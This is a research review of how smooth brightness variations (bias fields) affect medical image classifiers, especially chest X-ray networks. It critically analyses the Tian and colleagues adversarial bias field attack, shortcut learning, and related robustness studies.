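Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, looked for a link between the frequencies in an image and classifiers' errors. All three work at AZmed, which develops software for reading X-rays. They trained DenseNet-121 classifiers on images from Stanford and tested them on three other collections. For each test image, they calculated how much signal it had at each frequency, averaged over all directions, then grouped images whose profiles had similar shapes.

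For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in the NIH ChestX-ray14 dataset, the overall AUROC was 0.835, but it was only 0.645 in the worst group when the images were split by frequency profile. Splitting the same images by age, sex or beam direction gave values between 0.824 and 0.863, so the usual patient data did not reveal this weakness.

The size of that gap is uncertain. The worst group combined images left over from clusters of fewer than ten, and the worst of several groups will look bad partly by chance. On images from a Spanish hospital, the equivalent leftover group did better than average for two of the three diseases. A different clustering method gave a more reliable result. AUROC varied more between its frequency groups than between random groups of the same size and disease mix, sometimes almost twice as much.

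None of this shows that the bias field is the cause, because sharpness, noise and processing software also change the profile, and averaging over all directions hides which side of an image is brighter.

Evidence from breast X-rays suggests that networks rely on fine detail. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* reports that removing high frequencies made networks less confident about soft tissue lesions and worse at separating them from normal tissue, while radiologists were almost unaffected. A network that depends on fine detail may be fairly tolerant of smooth shading, but it may also depend on smooth variations in brightness.

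Outside X-ray imaging, results vary with the task. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify images by texture, including images of fabrics, types of ground and bowel tissue on microscope slides. The networks relied heavily on a few of the lowest frequencies, which the team attributes to background features such as shading and camera effects. Artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, cut accuracy by as much as 70%. Removing the lowest frequencies before training improved accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary images and up to 40% on altered ones.

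Shrinking the images made the dependence stronger. For the bowel slides, the lowest component accounted for 24% of accuracy at 224 by 224 pixels and 35% at 56 by 56. This could matter for X-ray classifiers, which shrink much larger originals, although the team tested no X-rays. The lowest component in their method is the average brightness of the whole image, so some of the dependence is on overall brightness rather than shading.

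*Frequency Domain Enhanced U-Net for Low-Frequency Information-Rich Image Segmentation* (2025) reports the opposite, that convolutional networks respond weakly to low frequencies and most strongly to middle ones. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) could reconcile these findings. It reports that a network can learn to use whichever frequencies, low or high, separate the classes in its training data.

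A network's response also depends on what it learned before its medical training. *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging* (Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2024) compared networks first trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, with networks first trained on RadImageNet, a collection of medical scans, and measured which image frequencies most affected each network's error. The ImageNet networks were more sensitive to middle and high frequencies, and the RadImageNet networks to low ones. The difference largely persisted after further training on CT scans of the lungs and MRI scans of the knee. Two X-ray classifiers with the same architecture and similar accuracy could therefore react differently to the same bias field.

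### When the field becomes a false cue

A network can also learn from the bias field itself. Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a network learns to use a feature that predicts the label in its training data but is not a sign of the disease.

Suppose a hospital supplies 1,000 training images. Half come from a bedside machine with a recognisable brightness pattern, and 300 of those 500 patients have pneumonia. The other half come from a wall stand, and 100 of those patients have pneumonia. A classifier that uses only the bedside brightness pattern reaches an AUROC of 0.71 without any information about the lungs.

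At a second hospital, pneumonia might be equally common on both machines, and the same classifier would score 0.5. If the sicker patients there used the wall stand, with the proportions swapped, it would score 0.29. In the notation of distribution shift, the relation between the field $B$ and the diagnosis $Y$ has changed:

$$P_s(Y|B)\neq P_t(Y|B)$$

where $s$ is the first hospital and $t$ the second.

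This kind of failure can also occur without an uneven image. If an engineer recalibrates the bedside detector and the pattern disappears, a classifier that relied on the pattern will start giving sick patients lower scores, even though the images have improved.

Experiments show that networks pick up very faint cues of other kinds. Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (*Source Matters*, 2024) added artificial cues to chest X-rays and CT scans, including noise and smoothing too slight to see. They put a cue mainly in images with the disease during training, then only in images without the disease during testing.

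The more closely the cue matched the disease in training, the worse the networks did on the reversed test. In CT scans with slight smoothing, the AUROC of networks pretrained on ImageNet fell from 0.7 to 0.01, so they ranked nearly every healthy image above every diseased one. For networks pretrained on RadImageNet, it fell from 0.83 to 0.6. On chest X-rays, smoothing also harmed the ImageNet networks more, but noise harmed both kinds about equally. The training sets were small, with only 248 X-rays for detecting lung masses, and networks trained on larger sets might rely more on the disease itself.

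Smoothing and noise mostly affect fine detail, whereas a bias field varies gradually across the image. Lu and colleagues found that networks overfitted to an artefact when its frequencies matched those the networks already favoured. By that reasoning, networks first trained on medical scans might be more likely to learn a bias field as a cue, even though they resisted most of the artificial cues. Neither study tested this.

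### Evidence from image backgrounds

Real datasets contain unintended cues. Dhar and Shamir (2021), in *Evaluation of the benchmark datasets*, trained networks on parts of images with no relevant content. Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024), in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*, explain that the procedure was to cut a 20-by-20-pixel square from a seemingly blank corner of each image and use only these squares for training and testing.

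The squares were enough to identify the person in a set of face photographs 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.57% for guessing. They were enough to identify the category of endoscopy images of the digestive tract 30.75% of the time, compared with 12.5%.

A bias field would change the average brightness of a corner, so it could produce results like these, but sensor noise, image compression or room lighting could too. A patch of 20 pixels is also too small to show much of a smooth gradient.

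Erukude and colleagues then tried to detect such cues without a blank background by filtering whole images and checking whether accuracy fell. On everyday photographs, it fell from 59% to 49.5% after they smoothed the images and applied a wavelet transform, which separates an image into coarse and fine parts. On lung CT scans, it stayed at about 70%. They interpret stable accuracy as a warning that the network may be using traces of the imaging process, but signs of lung disease could also survive the filters. Neither background study isolates the bias field or reports patch results for X-rays.

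In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) blacked out a rectangle around the lungs in chest X-rays and trained DenseNet-121 on the remainder. The networks still reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 for pleural effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the beam direction reached 0.72 and 0.60, so the images held information beyond those three facts.

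Some of that information is probably medical, since tubes, body shape and fluid near the edge of the mask can all indicate illness. The team also varied the overall brightness at random during training, which should make a network less likely to use global intensity as a cue. This would leave the relative shading of a bias field intact, so the experiment can't rule out that shading as a cue.

Equipment and location can be strong predictors too. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on software for detecting shortcuts, cites a case in which scanner identity perfectly predicted hip fracture labels. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical AI, describes pneumonia models that learned which hospital took the X-ray. Slow changes in brightness may be enough to identify a source. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), networks identified which collection a photograph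 came from with 70.4% accuracy using only low frequencies, compared with 79.2% using only high frequencies.

However, a network that can detect a cue does not necessarily use it. Sutariya and Petersen point to earlier work in which disease classifiers encoded patients' race about as strongly as a network trained only on everyday photographs, so training on diagnosis had apparently done little to strengthen that encoding. Similarly, a network might be able to identify an X-ray machine from its bias field and still base its diagnosis on the lungs.

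### Bedside images and disease

The bias field can work as a cue only if disease is more common in images with a particular brightness pattern. The direction of the beam provides an indirect check. The beam travels from back to front in the usual posteroanterior (PA) view, and from front to back in the anteroposterior (AP) view common at the bedside.

In *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, Yayan (2026) compared 67,299 PA and 44,805 AP images from ChestX-ray14 and calculated odds ratios adjusted for age and sex. The odds of a finding are the number of images with it divided by the number without it, so a ratio of 2 means that the odds are twice as high in AP images.

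| Finding | Odds ratio, AP compared with PA | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) | 3.27 | 3.07–3.48 |
| Infiltration (a looser term for hazy areas in the lung) | 1.90 | 1.84–1.96 |
| Pleural effusion | 1.66 | 1.60–1.72 |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 1.63 | 1.57–1.70 |
| Enlarged heart | 1.19 | 1.10–1.28 |

A network that trains on this dataset could therefore gain some accuracy just by recognising AP images. If these images tend to have a characteristic bias field, as the problems with portable detectors suggest they might, the network could use the field to recognise them. It could also use many other cues instead, such as the heart looking larger in AP images and patients often lying down and breathing in less deeply.

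Yayan trained no network and measured no bias field, so the analysis shows only that disease labels and beam direction are associated. Most of that association may reflect how sick the patients were, and the dataset has no measure of severity to adjust for. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because many patients appear more than once and the analysis treats their images as independent. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, which may describe bedside images differently.

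Yayan suggests comparing AP and PA images of the same patients, which would separate the effect of projection from that of illness. The comparison would still not separate the effect of the bias field from those of posture and magnification. A more direct test would follow Juodelyte and colleagues by adding a realistic field mainly to images of sick patients in the training set, then to images of healthy patients instead in the test set. They list intensity differences caused by equipment among possible false cues but did not test them.

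## The adversarial bias field attack on chest X-ray classifiers

Tian and colleagues tested chest X-ray classifiers directly on bias fields chosen to cause errors. Their paper, released in 2020 and published at the multimedia conference ICME in 2021, describes an algorithm that takes one X-ray and one network and searches for a smooth brightness change that makes the network misclassify the X-ray. The altered image is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed to make a model give a wrong answer.

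### Why a search over single pixels finds noise

Such a search uses the network's loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is far from the correct label. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

Taking logarithms turns a bias field into an added term, so the simplest attack adds a separate value $b_i$ to the logarithm of each pixel $i$, up to some limit $\epsilon$ in either direction. For small changes, the loss rises by about $\sum_i g_i b_i$, where the gradient $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss rises as pixel $i$ gets brighter. The attacker gains most by using the full limit everywhere, upwards where $g_i$ is positive and downwards where it is negative:

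$$\max_{|b_i|\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i g_i b_i=\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

If every pixel in an area has to change by the same amount, the change raises the loss by at most $\epsilon\,|\sum_i g_i|$. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have gradients of 3, −2, 2 and −2. Separate changes raise the loss by $9\epsilon$, but a shared change raises it by only $\epsilon$ because the effects nearly cancel. Gradients often change sign between neighbours, since edge filters have positive weights next to negative ones. The unrestricted "field" that raises the loss most therefore varies sharply from pixel to pixel.

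Tian and colleagues tried this on ResNet50, a common convolutional network. The attack fooled the network, but its pattern looked like noise rather than a real bias field. By the same arithmetic, a smooth attack should succeed less often because it gives up most of the available gain.

### A polynomial with warped coordinates

Their remedy is to search over the coefficients of a polynomial instead of over pixels. A warp $T_\theta$ first turns the coordinates $(x_i,y_i)$ of each pixel $i$ into new ones, $(u_i,v_i)$. The logarithm of the field at that pixel is then

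$$\log B_i=\sum_{j,k} a_{jk}\,u_i^{j}\,v_i^{k}\qquad\text{with } j,k\ge D_0 \text{ and } j+k\le D$$

The coefficients $a_{jk}$ set how much each term contributes. The highest degree, $D$, is 10, and $D_0$ controls how many of the lowest-degree terms are omitted. Without the warp $T_\theta$, the constant term changes the overall brightness, the $x$ term makes one side brighter than the other, and the $x^2$ term makes both sides differ from the middle. Higher powers let the brightness rise and fall more times across the image.

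$T_\theta$ is a thin-plate spline, a smooth warp set by the positions of control points. Moving a point gradually stretches the area around it, like moving a pin stuck in a flexible sheet. The warp applies only to the brightness pattern, so light and dark areas shift while the ribs and lungs stay in place. The main experiments used a 16 by 16 grid of control points, whose positions are $\theta$.

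The algorithm looks for the coefficients and control points that maximise

$$J-\lambda_a\|a\|_1-\lambda_\theta\|\theta-\theta_0\|_1$$

where $J$ is the loss on the altered image. The other two parts are L1 penalties, which add up absolute values. One grows with the size of the coefficients and the other with the distance of the control points from their unwarped positions $\theta_0$. Larger weights $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_\theta$ give gentler fields, presumably at the cost of fewer wrong answers.

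The search takes ten steps. At each step, the algorithm works out whether raising each coefficient would increase or decrease the objective, then moves the coefficient by 0.06 in the better direction, however large or small the benefit. It does the same for the control points. A coefficient that starts at zero and rises at every step ends at 0.6.

These settings allow strong fields. With natural logarithms, a coefficient of 0.6 makes the image 82% brighter wherever its term equals 1, and several terms can add together. The largest residual field Li and colleagues measured on real equipment was 33% from edge to edge. The penalties probably keep most fields well below the maximum, but Tian and colleagues report neither the values of $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_\theta$ nor the strength of the final fields.

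### Success rates

The team fine-tuned three pre-trained convolutional networks on a public collection of chest X-rays labelled "pneumonia" or "normal", which they reported as containing 5,863 images. Without an attack, accuracy was 88.62% for ResNet50, 87.82% for DenseNet121 and 88.94% for MobileNet.

They then ran white-box and transfer attacks. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target network and uses it to compute the field. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the field on one network and uses the altered image against another. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the target misclassifies, normally counting only those it classified correctly before the attack.

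| Network used to compute the field | Success against ResNet50 | Success against DenseNet121 | Success against MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 38.69% | 14.05% | 7.57% |
| DenseNet121 | 7.78% | 34.49% | 5.95% |
| MobileNet | 20.07% | 18.98% | 33.51% |

For comparison, the team ran five attacks that add noise, changing each pixel by at most 10% of the brightness range. Four of them succeeded on 94 to 100% of images in the white-box setting. The fifth, the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), succeeded on 68% of images with ResNet50 but only 29% with DenseNet121 and 30% with MobileNet, slightly less than the bias field. In the transfer setting, no noise attack succeeded on more than 2.53% of images.

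### What the attack does to accuracy

Tian and colleagues don't report accuracy after the attack or the number of images they attacked, but both can be worked out with some confidence. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Early Detection of Lung Diseases* (2025) reports that the collection comes with a fixed test set of 624 images, 234 normal and 390 with pneumonia. Sources disagree slightly about the size of the whole collection, but this doesn't affect the test set count. UCF's *Chest X-Ray Images Pneumonia*, a university web page, gives 5,863, but the three parts it lists add up to 5,856, the total in *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (2026).

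An accuracy of 88.62% on 624 images means 553 correct answers, and 38.69% of 553 is 214. All nine success rates in the table match a whole number of images in this way, to within 0.01 percentage points, if the team counted only images that the target network first classified correctly. The other two accuracies also match whole numbers. The following figures are therefore a calculation from the published percentages, not results from the paper:

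| | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 553 (88.6%) | 548 (87.8%) | 555 (88.9%) |
| Answers changed by the white-box attack | 214 | 189 | 186 |
| Correct after the white-box attack | 339 (54.3%) | 359 (57.5%) | 369 (59.1%) |
| Correct after the most successful transfer attack | 442 (70.8%) | 444 (71.2%) | 513 (82.2%) |

The white-box attack pushes the accuracy of all three networks below 62.5%, the score a program would get on the test set by always answering "pneumonia". The attacker knows the correct answer for each image and picks a field to make the network answer incorrectly, so this low accuracy doesn't mean that the networks have lost all information about the disease.

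The paper shows examples of healthy children classified as ill and ill children classified as healthy, but doesn't count them separately. False alarms may be easier to produce. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, trained nine networks on the same collection, and their ResNet-50 recognised 98.4% of the pneumonia cases in the test set but only 67.1% of the normal images. If the attacked ResNet50's 71 original errors were all false alarms, it had at most 163 normal images left to misclassify. At least 51 of the 214 successful attacks would then have made it miss a real case of pneumonia.

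### Which terms of the polynomial matter

Tian and colleagues varied the attack's settings to find out what makes it work. Its success rate on ResNet50 stayed between 37.6% and 38.3% as they changed the grid of control points from 4 by 4 to 16 by 16. They suspect that the attack had already reached its upper limit. A fine-grained warp is therefore unnecessary, though they did not test the attack without any warp.

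Removing the lowest terms had a much larger effect:

| $D_0$ | White-box success, ResNet50 | White-box success, DenseNet121 | White-box success, MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all terms) | 38.34% | 31.02% | 36.04% |
| 1 | 36.89% | 32.12% | 32.79% |
| 2 | 29.48% | 26.09% | 26.85% |
| 3 | 18.81% | 16.24% | 15.32% |

Tian and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller number of terms, which leaves fewer possible fields to search. But the missing terms are also the broadest and smoothest ones, so the result could mean that gentle shading causes most of the classifiers' errors. That would be more worrying for clinics, because X-ray equipment produces this kind of shading.

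The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because each step removes terms and also makes the remaining ones less smooth. As the formula is printed, the first step, $D_0=1$, removes the constant and every term that depends on only one coordinate, including the side-to-side linear slope that resembles the heel effect, yet success barely changed. Either such slopes contribute little, or the remaining terms and the warp can replace them. A better test would keep the low-degree terms and remove the high-degree ones, but the team kept $D$ at 10 throughout.

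It is also unclear exactly which terms each setting removed. For $D_0=1$, the printed sum has 45 terms, but the paper's formula for the number of coefficients gives 55.

The results are also inconsistent between the main comparison and one row of this experiment, although both use a 16 by 16 grid with $D_0=1$. White-box success on ResNet50 is 38.69% in one and 36.89% in the other. For fields computed on DenseNet121 and used against ResNet50, success is 7.78% in one and 14.65% in the other, or 43 images against 81. The paper doesn't explain the difference or report repeated runs. With the second set of numbers, accuracy after the white-box attack would be about 56%, 60% and 60%, so the main conclusion still holds, but the individual transfer rates are unreliable.

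### Where in the chest the field acts

Tian and colleagues also tried to locate the parts of the image where the field causes the error. For each successful attack, they looked for a mask $M$, with a value for every pixel, that solves

$$\min_M\; f_y\big(M\odot X^a+(1-M)\odot X\big)+\lambda_1\|M\|_1+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(M)$$

Here $X$ is the original image, $X^a$ the altered one, and $f_y$ the network's score for the correct label. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The network receives the altered image where the mask is 1 and the original where it is 0. The second term keeps the mask small, and the third, total variation, keeps it from breaking up into scattered dots. The solution is a compact area where the field alone is enough to lower the correct label's score.

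The team averaged the masks for 240 X-rays that fooled ResNet50. The main comparison had only 214 successes, so some of the images must have come from another run or another part of the collection. The masks for single images seemed to follow the positions of organs, while the average mask was concentrated at the top and bottom of the image. Tian and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from brightness changes around organs and that network designers should account for spatial variation.

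The masks may partly show where the fields were strong, because a mask can't include an area that the field left unchanged. High powers of the coordinates are largest near the edges. If the coordinates run from −1 to 1, $x^6$ is 1 at the edge and 0.016 halfway to the centre. This would not explain why the top and bottom stood out more than the sides, so the networks may be more sensitive there. Comparing the masks with the strength of the fields would help test this, as would measuring the masks' overlap with organs, which the team judged by eye.

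### How realistic the fields are

The argument for using this attack instead of noise attacks is that bias fields, or uneven brightness, occur in ordinary X-rays at every hospital. Pixel-level noise designed to fool a network doesn't, so a network's weakness to it may never matter without an attacker. Tian and colleagues also found visible noise in the images from the other attacks.

That argument supports smooth fields in general more than these particular ones. A real residual field depends on a few factors, such as the anode angle, the distance to the tube and the detector's orientation. A degree-10 polynomial on a warped grid can take many shapes that no combination of these factors produces. The team also applied the fields to exported images, which had already been through the logarithm and the tone curve. They did not match the shape or strength of the fields to measurements from equipment.

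The paper's image-quality results are inconclusive. They use BRISQUE, which rates an image without comparing it to an original, with lower scores being better. The bias field scored about 29 and the noise attacks mostly scored between 28 and 31, so BRISQUE hardly distinguished the two. The score also improved as the team removed low-degree terms, even though they observed that the fields became less smooth.

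An attack on photographs suggests how much a physical limit might matter. In *AVA*, from largely the same group, Tian, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021) attacked networks using vignetting, the darkening towards the corners that lenses cause. One version could change only four parameters of a camera model, including the focal length and the tilt. In the white-box setting, it succeeded on 9 to 21% of everyday photographs, depending on the network. Another version, which could also adjust the darkening pixel by pixel, succeeded on 97 to 99%.

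Limiting the search to plausible camera settings therefore removed most but not all of the successes. The polynomial attack on X-rays lies somewhere between those two versions. A search restricted to tube angles, distances and detector positions would probably succeed less often than the published 34 to 39%, but how much less is hard to guess because X-rays differ from photographs.

### The missing random fields

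The experiment's largest gap is that the team never tested bias fields of the same strength that were not designed to fool the classifiers. They could have used random coefficients or swapped the fields between images.

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, controlled for the strength of adversarial noise. They computed the noise on one chest X-ray network and tested it on another, then repeated the test with the noise values shuffled among the pixels. Limited to 1% of the brightness range, the FGSM noise lowered the average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.55. The shuffled noise left it at 0.75, so the drop came from the noise's pattern, not its strength.

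The published results do not settle whether random bias fields of the same strength would also change the classifiers' answers. If they changed 10 or 20% of answers, the attack's search would explain little of its transfer success, and ordinary equipment faults might be dangerous. If they changed almost none, the attack would have found rare fields that are unlikely to occur by accident in hospitals.

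### Does smoothness make the attack transfer?

Tian and colleagues believe that their fields transfer better than noise because smooth, realistic changes exploit weaknesses that different networks share. The gap is large, 6 to 20% for the fields against at most 2.53% for noise, but the comparison may be unfair to the noise attacks. The team ran them with the default settings of a software package, and *Foolbox* (2017), the paper introducing the package, explains that its attacks are tuned automatically to find the smallest change that fools a network, and noise that only just fools one network is unlikely to fool another.

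Noise of a fixed size transfers well between chest X-ray networks. In experiments by Bortsova and colleagues, noise with the same 1% limit reduced the average AUROC from 0.78 to 0.50, no better than guessing, even though the two networks had different designs. Both networks were first trained on everyday photographs, which increased transfer on chest X-rays.

Another attack from the same group is evidence against smoothness as the explanation. In *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery Grading*, Cheng, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) altered the exposure of retinal photographs to fool networks that grade eye damage from diabetes. Their smooth version combined brighter and darker copies of each photograph at several scales. It succeeded on 98 to 100% of images in the white-box setting but only 8 to 11% when transferred to other networks. Dropping the multi-scale step made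 the changes noisier and raised transfer success to between 45 and 81%.

Smoothness reduced transfer in the retinal experiment. The X-ray fields may have transferred simply because they were strong, or because they had few adjustable parameters and so could not be tailored closely to one network. A random-field control would also help identify the reason.

### One collection of children's X-rays

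All the images come from a single children's hospital in Guangzhou, and the patients were one to five years old. Vangala and colleagues found a more specific problem when they trained a model on file properties, such as image dimensions and compression settings, without any pixels. Within the training images, the model distinguished pneumonia from normal with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) of 99.2%. On the official test set, it scored 49.6%, about the same as guessing.

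The two classes in the training set must have gone through different processing or storage. A network that learned to use this difference as a shortcut might be unusually sensitive to changes in brightness. Vangala and colleagues didn't show that any network does this, but the possibility is a reason to be careful about applying the attack results to classifiers trained on other images.

Robustness also varies widely between datasets. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) reviewed 16 earlier papers, including the one by Tian and colleagues, and found that each used only one chest X-ray dataset. Nine tested a single network design, so the bias field paper did better than most by testing three. Like most of the others, it tested no network with a strong defence.

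In their own experiments, Ghamizi and colleagues attacked six DenseNet121 networks that differed in their training data. Under the same kind of weak noise, the highest-ranked disease still matched the label for about 15% of images when the network had trained on the NIH collection, but for only about 1.4% when it had trained on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. The NIH network's match rate was 34% on CheXpert images and 3% on images from the Spanish collection PadChest. Some of these differences may have existed before the attack, since they don't report the same score for unaltered images, but a success rate from one dataset is still a poor guide to the rate on another.

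They also argue that a choice between two labels makes networks look more robust than they are, because classifiers that report many diseases at once are easier to attack. By that reasoning, a bias field might do more harm to a typical hospital classifier than to the networks in the experiment. A plain success rate counts all errors equally, but they would weigh errors by their consequences, since confusing two diseases with the same treatment does less harm than confusing two with different treatments.

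### Who could carry out the attack

An attacker would have to change the image file after the detector produces it and before the classifier reads it. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) list three ways to do this: altering stored images, breaking into the image-processing system, or changing data as it moves between systems. They expect the risk to grow as hospitals connect AI tools to their image archives and to cloud services.

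Bortsova and colleagues describe who might want to attack a medical image classifier. A clinic could make patients look sicker to justify treatment or claim more from an insurer, and a company could make a drug trial look more successful. These attackers may already have legitimate access to the images. Outsiders would need a security breach, which is plausible, since a 2020 investigation that the team cites found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers. However, access to read images doesn't necessarily allow someone to change them.

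The white-box results also assume that the attacker has the network's weights. Ghamizi and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a particular hospital. An employee of the developer might have the weights, and anyone could get them if they were public. Most other attackers would have to develop the attack on one network and hope it transferred to another. The published transfer rates of 6 to 20% probably overstate their chances, because the three networks were trained on the same data. Bortsova and colleagues found that noise attacks transferred substantially less well between networks of the same design when the training images differed. They advise developers of security-critical systems not to rely entirely on public datasets and standard pre-trained networks, and not to disclose design details.

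Anyone who can alter an X-ray could also swap it for another patient's, or perhaps change the classifier's answer directly. The advantage of a bias field would be that it could pass for an equipment fault if noticed. None of these papers reports a real case of such an attack.

### Later attacks on chest X-ray classifiers

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the bias field attack. More recent work also aims for realistic changes but produces them with generative models, which learn from examples what an X-ray looks like. *CoRPA* (2025) changes clinical concepts in a radiology report and generates a matching X-ray to imitate plausible misdiagnoses. It needs no access to the target network.

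Pal and colleagues use an image generator, guided by a short text prompt, to reconstruct a real X-ray. They then adjust the prompt's numerical representation until the classifier fails. For atelectasis (partial lung collapse), the attack lowered a DenseNet classifier's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing. The attack uses the classifier's gradients, and the team did not test whether it transfers to other classifiers.

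Unlike Tian and colleagues, they also asked a clinician to read the altered images. The clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images, but for only 73.8% of those from the test with many diseases. In the remaining quarter, the attack may have changed the visible signs of disease, so a different answer from the classifier would not necessarily be a mistake. Some strong bias fields could also change these signs, and only a similar reading by radiologists would show how many do.

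## How much accuracy is lost without an attacker

Tian and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy from about 88% to between 54% and 59%, using bias fields that an algorithm selected because they caused errors. The bias fields that ordinary X-ray equipment produces aren't selected this way, so they should lower accuracy less on average.

The direct way to measure the damage bias fields do without an attacker is to multiply ordinary test images by random smooth fields of realistic strength and count how many of a classifier's answers change. None of the studies below ran this test on X-rays. They instead measured the effects of a bias field in MRI, a global intensity change, a different make of X-ray machine, or extra noise.

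### What a direct test would need

A random-field test would need only a trained classifier and a set of labelled images. The detector measurements by Li and colleagues give realistic strengths, from under 1% for a freshly calibrated detector to 33% for a reversed one. Researchers could vary the strength and direction of the field at random, then report the AUROC and the share of patients whose classification changes at a fixed threshold.

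Measuring a small effect requires a large test set. Tian and colleagues probably used one with 624 images. If random fields changed 1% of the answers in that set, that would be about six images, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 2%. Some public collections have tens of thousands of test images and would give a much more precise estimate.

Photographs of X-rays come fairly close to the images such a test would use. For *CheXphoto*, Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2020) used a phone on a tripod to photograph 10,507 chest X-rays displayed on a computer monitor. Between batches they changed the room, the lighting, the screen's finish or the position of the tripod. A physician took another 1,000 photographs by hand. The team also altered digital X-rays, for example by adding a white circle at a random position to imitate glare on glossy film.

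Like a bias field, room lighting and glare affect some parts of an image more than others. But glare adds light instead of multiplying the signal, so it is more like the haze from scattered radiation. The photographs also contain tilted views and interference patterns from the screen. The paper presents the collection as a resource for testing classifiers and gives no accuracy figures.

### A bias field in brain scans

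Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, applied a multiplicative bias field to brain MRI scans rather than X-rays. They tested five public encoders, networks that turn a 3D scan into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The scans came from 95 patients with brain tumours at six centres in Nigeria, with four types of scan per patient.

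The field is brightest at the centre of the scan and fades in every direction:

$$B = 1-\lambda\left[\left(\frac{\Delta x}{H}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta y}{W}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta z}{D}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\Delta x$, $\Delta y$ and $\Delta z$ are the distances from the centre, $H$, $W$ and $D$ are the dimensions of the scan, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The team used five values of $\lambda$ from 0.6 to 1.4. The formula gives these gains:

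| $\lambda$ | Centre | Halfway to a corner | Middle of a face | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (weakest) | 1 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1.4 (strongest) | 1 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0 |

At the strongest setting, the formula gives values slightly below zero in the corners, and the team replaced negative pixel values with zero. The corners of a brain scan contain air, so the field over the brain is much milder. It probably varies by about 10 to 35%, depending on the setting. This range is similar to that of the stronger residual fields that Li and colleagues found on X-ray detectors.

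To measure the effect, Mielcarz and colleagues checked whether patients whose scans looked alike to an encoder still looked alike after the change. Let each row of $X$ be the encoder's list of numbers for one patient's original scan, and the same row of $Y$ the list for the altered scan. After subtracting the average list from each set, they calculated linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

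The symbol $\|\cdot\|_F$ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A CKA of 1 means the pattern of similarities between patients is unchanged, and lower values mean more distortion.

The team found that increasing the strength of the bias field lowered CKA more consistently across the five encoders than noise, blur or gamma changes did. 3DINO was the most stable encoder overall, although strong fields gradually lowered its CKA too. BrainFM deteriorated steadily, and Neuro-SimCLR was also fairly sensitive.

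Neither more training data nor specialisation in brain scans guaranteed stability. 3DINO was trained on about 100,000 scans of many organs, whereas BrainIAC, the encoder most sensitive to artefacts in general, was trained only on brain MRI. The encoders also differ in design and training method, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

CKA can't be converted into a loss of accuracy. Suppose a classifier calculates its score as $w\cdot z+c$, where $z$ is the list of numbers the encoder produces for a patient and $w$ and $c$ are fixed weights. If the bias field adds the same list $d$ to every patient's $z$, CKA stays at 1, because it subtracts the average list, which removes $d$. Every score shifts by $w\cdot d$, so the AUROC stays the same, but patients near the threshold can get a different answer. CKA can also fall because of changes in numbers that the classifier ignores.

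The team also tested a separate network, TumorSynth, which outlines tumours and brain tissue. They compared its outlines before and after each change using the Dice score, which is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines with no overlap. Ghosting, which adds displaced copies of the image, reduced the average score from 0.79 at the mildest setting to 0.69 at the strongest. The bias field had a comparatively small effect, so a field that steadily distorts one network's internal numbers can have little effect on another network's output. The Dice scores measure how much the outlines changed, not whether they were correct.

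Some of these results probably apply to X-rays. The same multiplication acts on the pixels, and the effect is likely to grow with the strength of the field and differ between networks. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over, for several reasons:

- The simulated field fades equally on opposite sides, whereas the heel effect makes one side of an X-ray weaker than the other.
- Unlike in a brain scan, brightness in a chest X-ray already varies with the thickness of the body, which could make a network more tolerant of shading or make the shading harder to separate from anatomy.
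- X-ray systems usually take a logarithm and apply a tone curve before anyone runs a classifier, so the field no longer simply multiplies the image.
- The original MRI scans came from 1.5-tesla scanners and probably contained some real bias field. The experiment may therefore have measured the effect of strengthening a field, not of introducing one.

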